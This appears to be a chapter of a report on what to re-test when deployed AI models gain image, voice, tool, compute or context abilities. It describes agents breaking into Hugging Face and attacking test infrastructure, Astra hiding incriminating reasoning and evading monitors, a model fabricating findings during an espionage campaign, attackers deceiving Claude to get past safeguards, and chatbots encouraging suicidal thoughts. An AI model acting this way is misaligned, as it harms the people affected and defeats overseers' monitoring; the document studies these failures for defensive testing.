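Adversarial prompts led to a forbidden image 1.1% of the time in one version of Images 2.5 and 1.4% in the other, compared with 1.6% in Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. The highest rates, about 3%, were in the category for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. The published figures still don't list forged documents separately, so readers can't tell how often a request for a fake invoice succeeds.

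OpenAI's Images 2.0 added an invisible watermark to the image itself, and Images 2.5 uses SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. A watermark in the image is more likely to survive a screenshot than metadata attached to the file. But it protects an employer only if the employer's software checks for it, and a forger can use another company's model.

The next update came on 4 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announces short animations, 50% faster generation and more precise editing, and reports usage of 4 billion images a week. At that volume, a misuse found in one image in a million would produce 4,000 such images a week.

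### Grok and the editing of real people's photographs

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where it replies publicly to posts that address it. On 29 December 2025, X launched a feature that let people alter pictures by giving Grok a short instruction such as "put her in a bikini". Two days later Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature rose sharply.

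In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted the pictures for the New York Times using data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect pictures of women and one to classify them as sexual or not, and checked a selection by eye. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women.

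The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, sampled 20,000 images at random from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced over 11 days. It classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies a total of about 3 million sexualised images. The two estimates differ largely because the Center also counted men and children and used a broad definition that included anyone in underwear or swimwear.

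With a sample this large, the sampling error on the 65% is less than a percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise. The Center extrapolated from 101 sexualised images of children in its sample to about 23,000, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could move either figure further. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that the Center also did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or establish who had consented. Three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, and the number that depicted a real person against their will is lower by an unknown amount.

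On 8 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that X announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user. Conger and colleagues then found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and that the limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children were still publicly accessible on X. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated material still on the Grok platform.

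Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations, and several countries banned Grok. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its inquiry into X in January and can fine the company up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The Grok inquiry has moved more slowly than the product did, and nine months after opening it Ofcom was still issuing progress reports, most recently *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

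Software that undresses people in photographs existed long before this feature. One of the largest forums for such material, Mr. Deepfakes, hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. At its average rate, Grok produced more than that number of images within hours, though the totals are not directly comparable because a video takes more work than a still image. Users of the feature no longer had to find a specialised site, and it published the results on a large social network, often where the person depicted would see them. Publicity from the network's owner, Musk, also contributed, since the surge began with his posts. Output dropped when X began charging for the feature, which is good evidence that easy access had driven much of the volume.

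A test of image quality would have missed all this, because the harm came from letting users supply a photograph of a real person and publishing the result. The risk was also well known. Nine months earlier, OpenAI had listed image-to-image transformation first among the new risks of GPT-4o's image generation, and at launch it did not allow edits to realistic photographs of children. It enforced that rule with a classifier, which it tested on close to 4,000 images. The classifier recognised 97% of the photographs of children. About one in five of the images it labelled as children did not show children, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. Ordinary users got past Grok's safeguards with one-line requests, so a tester with photographs of a few consenting adults could have found the failure before launch.

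### Copying a voice from a short sample

Older speech software needed hours of recordings from the person it imitated. Current systems learn from many thousands of speakers how voices differ in pitch, timbre, accent and rhythm, so a short sample is enough to specify which voice to use. Some systems convert the sample into a list of numbers that describes the speaker and generate speech from it. Others treat the sample as the start of a recording and continue it with new words. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft took the second approach in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*. After training on 60,000 hours of English speech, their system could imitate a speaker it had not been trained on from three seconds of audio.

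OpenAI had a comparable system, Voice Engine, by late 2022 and used it for the preset voices in its products. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024) described the system's ability to clone a voice from 15 seconds of audio. OpenAI gave it to a small group of partners, who had to get the speaker's explicit consent, tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and not let their own users create voices. OpenAI also added watermarks and monitored use. Before any wide release, it wanted services to verify that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and to keep a list of prominent people whose voices nobody could copy. It also urged banks to stop authenticating customers by voice. A year later, OpenAI had still not released Voice Engine generally.

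In this case the technology was in wide use, and only the version that let users upload a sample was withheld.

GPT-4o raised a different problem because it could take in and produce speech directly. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally continued in a voice like the user's. In one recording, the model breaks off, shouts "No!" and carries on in a voice resembling the tester's. Nobody had added a cloning feature, but a model that has learned to continue audio can pick up a voice from the conversation in the same way that the Microsoft system picks one up from a sample.

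OpenAI restricted GPT-4o to preset voices and added a classifier that compared its speech with them and ended the conversation if the voice deviated. In the company's internal tests in 2024, which covered one model and one set of recordings, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4% of its alarms in English were false. A filter that reads a transcript could not do this, because a sentence like "I've lost my phone, can you send me some money?" is harmless as text, and the danger depends on whose voice says it.

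### Whether people can hear the difference

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested how well people detect clones from the commercial service ElevenLabs in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. When participants heard a real clip and a clone of the same speaker, they said both were the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was real or artificial, they correctly identified artificial voices only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

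In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found an even smaller difference. Their listeners judged 58% of cloned voices to be human, compared with 62% of real human voices and 41% of artificial voices not based on a specific person. At least with the tools they used, cloning a specific person produced more convincing speech than generating a generic voice.

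Neither experiment reproduces a fraudulent phone call. A clone could be harder to detect on a real call, because the participants knew that some voices were fake and could listen calmly, while the target of a fraud is often frightened and in a hurry, and a phone line hides flaws. It could also be easier to detect, because the participants were listening to strangers. A mother may notice something wrong with her son's voice that they would miss, and she can ask a question that only he could answer. The experiments are still enough for deciding what to test, because they support the narrower conclusion that a developer can't rely on listeners to detect a clone. The safeguards therefore have to act before the audio reaches listeners.

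Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined one such safeguard in its *Assessment of AI Voice Cloning Products* (March 2025). It tried to clone a voice from publicly available audio using products from six companies. With four of them (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify), it succeeded and encountered no technical check that the speaker had agreed. Those companies relied on users to confirm that they had the right to clone the voice, typically by ticking a box. Descript and Resemble AI made cloning harder. The companies may have changed their procedures since, but the test is easy enough to repeat after every update.

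Little of the harm from voice cloning can be traced to OpenAI's upgrades, because other companies were already selling it. In January 2024, two months before OpenAI described Voice Engine, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. If another company released a similar tool today, it might give a determined fraudster little new ability, since he can open an account elsewhere. The Grok case suggests that adding voice cloning to a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people already use would increase the risk more. For both voices and photographs, the risk depends at least as much on how many people can use the feature and what consent it requires as on the quality of the copy.

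### Tests that each gain calls for

When a model gets better at drawing text, its developer should test:

- Forged documents. Testers without editing skills ask for receipts, invoices, bank statements and identity documents, and for changes to genuine ones. They submit the results to the kind of check that a real recipient uses, and record the acceptance rate, the number of attempts and the time taken, next to the same figures for a template website.
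- Text inside images, in both directions. Testers photograph or draw a forbidden request and upload it, then ask for refused material as a poster or diagram. An expert judges whether the content is accurate enough to help someone. If the model makes animations, the filters have to catch text that appears in only a few frames.
- Marks of origin. Testers crop, compress, screenshot and re-photograph images, and measure how often a detector still recognises them.

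When a model starts to accept photographs for editing, or edits them better:

- Real people's likeness. With photographs of consenting adults, testers ask for sexual or compromising changes in plain words, in euphemisms and in several languages, and try close variants of whatever the filters block. They repeat this in every app, website and programming interface that offers the feature.
- Recognition of children. Sexual images of children are illegal to produce in many countries even for testing, so testers measure how reliably the system recognises a child in ordinary, lawful photographs and refuses to edit them.

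When a model can produce speech in new voices:

- Consent checks. With a colleague's permission, testers try to clone the colleague's voice from public recordings, and try to pass any spoken consent check with a recording or another clone.
- Unintended imitation. Testers hold long conversations in different accents and with background noise, and use speaker-recognition software to detect when the model drifts towards the user's voice.
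- Convincing imitation. People who know the speaker listen to clones at telephone quality, mixed with genuine recordings, and testers also play the clones to the voice-authentication systems that banks still use.

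## What to re-test when a model can run code, use tools or compute for longer

Better images and voices usually arrive with a new model or an announced feature, but a deployed model can also become more capable without any change to its weights. For example, a model may get a digit wrong when it multiplies two nine-digit numbers unaided, but with a calculator it will almost always get the answer right.

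Extra computation can help in a similar way. A model that is allowed to use more tokens (the short chunks of text that language models write in) can work through more steps, notice a mistake and start again. A scaffold extends this by storing notes, dividing a job among several copies of the model and picking the best of their answers.

### Where the extra ability comes from

Goemans and colleagues call such improvements "non-model gains", meaning they come from neither a model's initial training nor the standard training that follows it. They sort these gains by source into inference gain, systems gain and asset gain.

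Inference gain is the improvement from using more computation when people run a model. It became important in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 models. Extra computation had done little for earlier models, but reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made models better at using it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Inference gain can also weaken the protection from a closed model's filters, because an attacker who can get the same result by running a freely downloadable model for longer doesn't need to get past them.

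Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds, elaborate prompts and extra training for a narrow use. Google's Big Sleep is the paper's main example, and several outside groups have since built their own systems for finding software flaws. Once someone publishes a scaffold's design, anyone can copy it.

Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers lack. The paper's examples include undisclosed software flaws, data on non-public pathogens, specialised military hardware and government expertise in nuclear physics. Nobody outside the organisations that hold these assets can easily estimate how much they add.

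Goemans and colleagues argue that testing before release cannot find all of these gains. The developer would have to test a growing number of scaffolds with large budgets, which is expensive, and customers would still think of others. Some of the best techniques do not exist yet on release day, and the developer may never see the restricted assets. They therefore suggest asking what an attacker with a given amount of money and time could get out of the model, instead of searching for its limit. They also suggest reassessing deployed models when new techniques appear.

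The paper considers the opposing view that base models remain the main constraint. Big Sleep and other famous agents ran on models at or near the frontier, and an agent built on a weak model is still weak, even with a good scaffold. The paper accepts that the best models may set the upper limit, but argues that more people can reach a dangerous level below it as cheap techniques spread. Both positions can be right about different harms. New models matter most for tasks that only the strongest models can do, but a new scaffold or a larger compute budget may be enough for a task that a model from last year nearly managed.

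### How large the gains are

An early attempt to put these gains on a common scale came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They asked how much more computation a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. If C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the amount needed to train one that performs as well without the enhancement, then:

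compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, Toolformer, a small model given extra training to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so on those tests the enhancement was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training computation. Most of the enhancements in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase, and the extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

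Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers' papers and did not have high confidence in any single figure. The gains were also narrower than those from more training. A calculator, for example, improves little besides arithmetic. Today's products already include most of these enhancements, so adding a search tool to a current model is unlikely to bring another factor of five. Their proposal for a "safety buffer" has held up better. It involves applying protections at a capability level below the one considered dangerous, to leave room for later enhancements.

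The most relevant recent measurements come from *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models unusually large token budgets on private hacking exercises. Recent models productively used 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical tests allow. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size took about twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

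AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses such results as the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For the best recent models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed the 32-step simulated network attack described earlier with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completed attacks. Newer models also benefited more from extra tokens than older ones, so a budget that was large enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

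*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit research institute MIRI, argues that extra tokens bring diminishing returns and that performance eventually levels off. AISI's results also show diminishing returns. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which AISI researchers led, reports that all ten models on the hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens, so if their performance levels off, it does so beyond the budgets tested.

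In other fields, the same research found anything from a large gain to almost none:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
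| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets are already large. HealthBench scores barely rose even with a budget more than 600 times the usual size. The gains in mathematics and expert knowledge varied widely between models, and the mathematics figure is based on only 12 problems.

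The evidence on scaffolds is less consistent. *ReCreate* (2026) tested five leading scaffolds on the same model, GPT-4o, with 300 software problems. The model solved 184 of the problems with at least one scaffold, but only 147 with the best single scaffold and 52 with every scaffold. A developer who tested only the best scaffold would have missed 37 problems that the model could solve with another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that the choice of scaffold changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points on a set of tasks for AI assistants. More capable models were not reliably less sensitive to the scaffold.

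By contrast, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding agents with METR's general-purpose scaffolds and found that neither company's agent did significantly better. Giving one of them four times as many tokens barely changed its result. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the commercial products, which are designed for a person to check in. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when there was no user to reply.

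A survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), gives some evidence that both the scaffold and the model affect performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of a set of software problems, depending on the scaffold. Scores for the newer Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. With one scaffold held fixed, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%.

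The view that base models matter most is fairly well supported in software engineering, where a competent scaffold already draws out most of a recent model's ability. It is less convincing in hacking, where a larger budget alone made the feasible tasks about seven times as long. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold can substantially change which models appear best on some benchmarks. Average scores can also hide important changes, since two scaffolds with the same score may solve different problems. A re-test should therefore list the tasks that the new set-up solves and the old one did not, and check whether any of them is a bottleneck on a route to harm.

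### What running code adds

A model that can run code can check its own work, act on other systems and repeat attempts with little effort. Each ability weakens a different reason for thinking the model is safe to release.

Suppose a model writes a working program 30% of the time. If it can run each draft to check whether it works, and can try up to five times, its chance of success rises to 83%, provided the attempts are independent. If it cannot tell which drafts work, its chance stays at 30%, because it has to submit one without knowing whether it is good.

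Repeated attempts help more when a model can tell whether its answers are right. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that on Humanity's Last Exam, which models took without tools, repeated attempts raised scores by 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and by 9 points when they were not. This feedback made less difference on the software benchmarks, probably because the models could check their code by running it. On HealthBench, models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one.

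An inability argument that relies on the model's mistakes is weaker once the model can check its own work. For example, a finding that a model's attack code usually fails gives little reassurance if the model can now detect the failure and fix the code. The argument is stronger where a computer cannot do the checking. No program can reliably predict whether a culture will grow, and AISI suggests that gains may be smaller where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 has poor strategic judgement would probably still hold if the model gained a new code tool. Access to laboratory equipment would matter more, because it could give the model real experimental results. Davidson and colleagues gave robotic hardware for making chemicals as an example of a narrow enhancement that could be dangerous.

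Once a model can act on other systems, its developer can no longer argue that it only gives advice. When a person has to carry out each suggestion, that person's skill and time limit the harm. A model that runs programs can take the steps itself, and a filter that checks its written answers may not detect a problem. For example, OpenAI dismissed the cyber risk of its image models in April 2026, but it could no longer do so if it connected one of them to a code tool.

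Outside evaluators rely on similar assumptions. METR assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed risks by automating AI research or copying itself beyond human control. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, citing the absence of "risk-critical changes to affordances" as one reason. Anyone who gives the model a powerful new tool therefore needs to check whether that finding still holds.

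A model that acts on other systems can also cause harm without a malicious user. In the summer of 2026, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new test based on this incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack it in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI later added to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

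A low success rate is less reassuring when attempts are cheap to repeat. AISI reports that a run on its hacking exercises with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, a model that succeeds in one run out of twenty costs about $200 per success, which is little protection against a determined attacker. Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, because it shows whether an attack is worth trying.

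A model with an average success rate of 5% may solve every task one time in twenty, so that an attacker can keep trying, or it may solve one task in twenty every time and the rest never, so that more attempts add nothing. Testers have to report results for each task to show which is the case. Repetition is also less useful when a failed attempt alerts the victim, though an attacker can avoid this by practising on a private copy of the victim's software.

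The cost per success can fall without any change to the model. If the price of tokens drops by 90%, a success that cost $200 will cost $20. A developer that relied on attacks being expensive when it released a model should re-test the model after a large price cut.

### An espionage campaign built around Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation in which attackers had already combined these abilities. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

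The group built a scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to security-testing tools, most of them freely available. The scaffold kept track of each attack, divided it into small jobs and gave these to copies of the model. The copies surveyed networks, searched for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords, sorted stolen data by value and wrote up the results. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, at a peak rate of several operations a second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from surveying a network to attacking it. In one example, the model worked for two to six hours and the human operator for 5 to 20 minutes.

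The model frequently exaggerated its findings and occasionally made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This obstacle may not last, since a model with the right tools can test passwords itself.

Anthropic's safeguards also failed for a time. The operators misled the model about who they were, and each small job looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic eventually detected them only because the activity was sustained. Over ten days, it investigated the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified victims where appropriate and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for detecting cyber misuse and began developing early detection for autonomous attacks and better methods for investigating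 operations spread across many accounts or targets.

Outsiders cannot check the 80 to 90% figure. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and did not explain how it weighed one task against another. It could also see only what the group did with Claude. A state-sponsored group could probably have attacked some of these organisations without AI. The clearest gain was in the number of targets, because a few people could supervise many attacks at once.

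A customer built the scaffold, so nothing in Anthropic's own record of changes would have prompted a re-evaluation. Account monitoring revealed the campaign and its scaffold, which Anthropic could then use in tests.

### How OpenAI's cyber classification rose

OpenAI rates its models' cyber capability, and the two levels that matter here are High and, above it, Critical. Critical roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. At the end of 2025, the company warned that coming models might reach High. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that scores on hacking exercises had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

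In February 2026 OpenAI deployed GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 5 March it extended that model's cyber safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*.

In June, OpenAI made an existing model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, both "more permissive and more capable" for authorised security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Only vetted companies and researchers could use it. Such an update weakens both of the usual arguments for release, because the model can do more and refuses less, so the restriction on access has to compensate for the added risk.

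GPT-5.6 Sol was still at High. For that generation, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's internal activity as well as its text for cyber misuse, and broadened its protection against general-purpose methods of getting around refusals.

Two events then led to much stricter controls. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research systems wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the immediate steps, including isolated test environments, restrictions on tools and networks, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent.

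OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened these controls. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the computation it supervised. OpenAI required it for all uses of Astra with tools, so whether the safeguard applied depended on the model's access to tools as well as on which model it was.

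On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The company suspected that the training data had included information about those flaws, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Outside the benchmark, experts saw it find unknown weaknesses in a well-protected browser and operating system.

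OpenAI released Astra two days later with several layers of protection. In tests, the model refused 91.5% of adversarial prompts seeking forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. That comparison may overstate Astra's advantage if the prompts included attacks developed against older models, as those in a similar test in its system card did. OpenAI also applied stricter refusals to accounts it considered risky and initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced functions. The company acknowledged that these measures would sometimes block legitimate work, including that of defenders.

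The release also depended on monitoring, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and reveals less incriminating information in it. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. A re-test after a change to Astra's tools or running time should therefore include the monitors, because longer and more complicated jobs give them more chances to miss something.

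OpenAI continued to build specialised versions of its models. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model for finding and confirming exploitable flaws, trained to stay within the limits researchers set. The company offers access through Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, and published a separate system card.

The two rises in level, to High and then to Critical, both came with new models, which supports the view that better base models drive the largest changes. But OpenAI says Astra has Critical capability "with the right tools and access", and its published benchmark results come from the configuration for trusted security users. The level describes what the weights can do in a favourable set-up, so someone who changes the set-up needs to know how favourable the tested one was.

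### Tests that these changes call for

The table lists changes to a deployed model that can raise its ability while the weights stay the same.

| Change | What to test | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| A larger budget for each task, or a large price cut | The hardest tasks from the release tests, at several budgets | Success and cost per success at each budget |
| A new scaffold, whether the developer or an outsider built it | The same tasks in the new scaffold, the old one and a simple alternative | Tasks that only the new scaffold solves |
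| Permission to run code | Tasks that the model failed because of errors it could now detect | Success with and without the code tool |
| Access to other systems | Long tasks in a simulated setting that contains things the model must leave alone | How often it oversteps, and whether monitors notice in time to stop it |
| Restricted data or specialised equipment | Tasks in which the new asset could supply a missing step | Success with and without the asset |

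A good starting point for the compute budget is the largest amount a likely attacker could afford. Testers can then plot success against the number of tokens. If the curve is still rising at the end, the result is only a lower bound. AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget, the point at which extra tokens stop enabling the model to do new kinds of task. Cost per success is another guide, because it usually falls as the budget grows, then rises when the model uses tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong.

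These tests can be affordable. One suite that AISI has used contains 71 hacking tasks. At the institute's average of $10 a run, running each task five times would cost about $3,500. The largest network simulations would cost more, and so would building new tasks. New tasks are still necessary when a model already scores close to 100%, because the old ones can no longer measure a gain.

The developer should test the model with the scaffold its customers use and with at least one that the developer did not design. If programmers can access the model directly, the developer's own application is only one of many possible scaffolds, and a good result with it is weak evidence about the others. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new techniques.

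Safeguard tests should cover whole jobs as well as single requests. Testers should split a harmful goal into harmless-looking tasks across several sessions and accounts, and measure how far the work gets before the system stops it. They should also check that filters and monitors cover the actions of every new tool, including programs that keep running after the model finishes its reply.

These tests need a secure environment. The Hugging Face incident happened during a capability test, so a developer that adds tools or removes refusals to find a model's limits may create the danger it is testing for. The environment should be cut off from the internet, hold no real passwords and have someone on duty who can stop the run.

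Asset gain is the hardest to test because the developer may have no right to see the data or equipment. A government agency that connects a model to classified material has to run the tests itself. The developer can give the agency its test methods and, as a baseline, the model's results without the asset.

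## What to re-test when a model's context or memory grows

Besides code tools and extra computing time, a deployed model may gain a larger context window, the amount of text or other input it can take into account at once. The original ChatGPT had a window of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, so it lost the start of a conversation after a handful of exchanges. Some current models accept more than a million tokens, or over 700,000 words at the same rate. Many products also have memory, which stores details from one conversation and supplies them to the model in later ones.

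### What more context and memory make possible

A model with a large context window can read a whole program at once and notice a security flaw caused by two distant files handling the same data differently. It can also compare thousands of archived pages without someone first picking out the relevant ones. A model with memory can continue a conversation for weeks and return to what the user said earlier about a job, a marriage or an illness.

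A model's advertised context window can be much larger than the part it uses well. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on simple multi-step tasks followed by up to 200,000 random tokens. On harmless tasks, the score of GPT-4.1-nano, which has an advertised window of one million tokens, fell from 80% to 40%. The score of Grok 4 Fast, which has an advertised window of two million, fell to zero. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 percentage points. Newer models probably do better, but a developer still has to measure how much of a new window adds ability.

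Profiling is one harm that depends on reading a lot of text at once. Suppose a stalker collects three years of a woman's public posts. One complains about a late train, another mentions a Tuesday dance class, and a third thanks a local vet. None of them gives her address, but together they may show where she will be on Tuesday evening. A patient person could work this out in a weekend, so the model mainly reduces the effort, which lets the stalker repeat the search for many targets. A filter that checks each post separately would not flag any of them. Memory creates a related risk for the user, because anyone who gets into the account can ask for a summary of what the model has stored.

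Other harms depend on how long a conversation lasts. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes a study of 19 real conversations in which chatbots amplified people's distorted beliefs, leading some of them to take dangerous actions. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) argues that these delusions could not have taken the form they did without larger context windows and memory. Such cases are rare, but with so many users, even a rare problem can affect many people. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be 750,000 of the 500 million weekly users it reported in spring 2025.

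The evidence on dependence is weaker. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a four-week study of 981 people in which those who used an assistant more each day reported more loneliness and less socialising, but this may be because lonely people use assistants more. The paper also cites a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults that supports a causal effect. People assigned a deliberately flattering assistant became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

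### Why safeguards weaken over long conversations

Developers have mostly trained models to refuse harmful requests using short examples, often a single message and a reply. In a long conversation, the model's own earlier replies are also part of its input. Language models pick up patterns from their input, so a model that has partly complied with a harmful request is more likely to do so again.

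*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to re-test. It identifies a direction in the internal activity of three openly available models that tracks how closely a model keeps to its trained role as a helpful assistant. Coding and other bounded tasks kept the models in that role, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature drew them away from it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, a model drifted from the role until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping activity along this direction within its normal range prevented this, which is good evidence that the drift contributed to the harmful reply.

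Separate filters can also miss harmful text in long inputs. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 filter set-ups on short harmful passages hidden in harmless Wikipedia text, with inputs of 256 to about 33,000 words. As the inputs grew longer, the share of harmful ones that the filters caught fell by 50 percentage points on average.

To find out why, the researchers also filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage. Detection fell from 85% to 68% with the copies, and from 76% to 25% with harmless text. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution rather than length itself. Checking the input in smaller chunks improved detection, but a filter that reads chunks separately can miss a danger that appears only when someone combines them, as in the stalker's search. The longest inputs tested were less than 5% of a million-token window.

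### Safety results at different lengths

By 2024, researchers had found that longer inputs weakened refusals in some models. Later benchmarks show that the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model.

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models of the 2024 generation on 1,543 risky instructions written to accompany documents averaging 5,424 words. GPT-4o answered safely 73.7% of the time without the documents and scored 40.4% with them. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, because the long version counted as safe only if the model answered safely both with the instruction before the document and with it after. If length had no effect and the two answers were independent, GPT-4o would have scored about 54%, so a real decline remains. Most of the decline came with the first 500 words of relevant text, and further length changed little, though safety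 kept falling for two Llama models as the text grew.

In the experiments by Hadeliya and colleagues, random padding raised GPT-4.1-nano's refusals of harmful tasks from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's refusals started at about 80% and fell to roughly 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half the original rate according to its results section. GPT-5's refusals stayed very high. GPT-4.1-nano also got worse at harmless tasks and may have refused out of confusion, so its higher refusal rate is not clearly an improvement.

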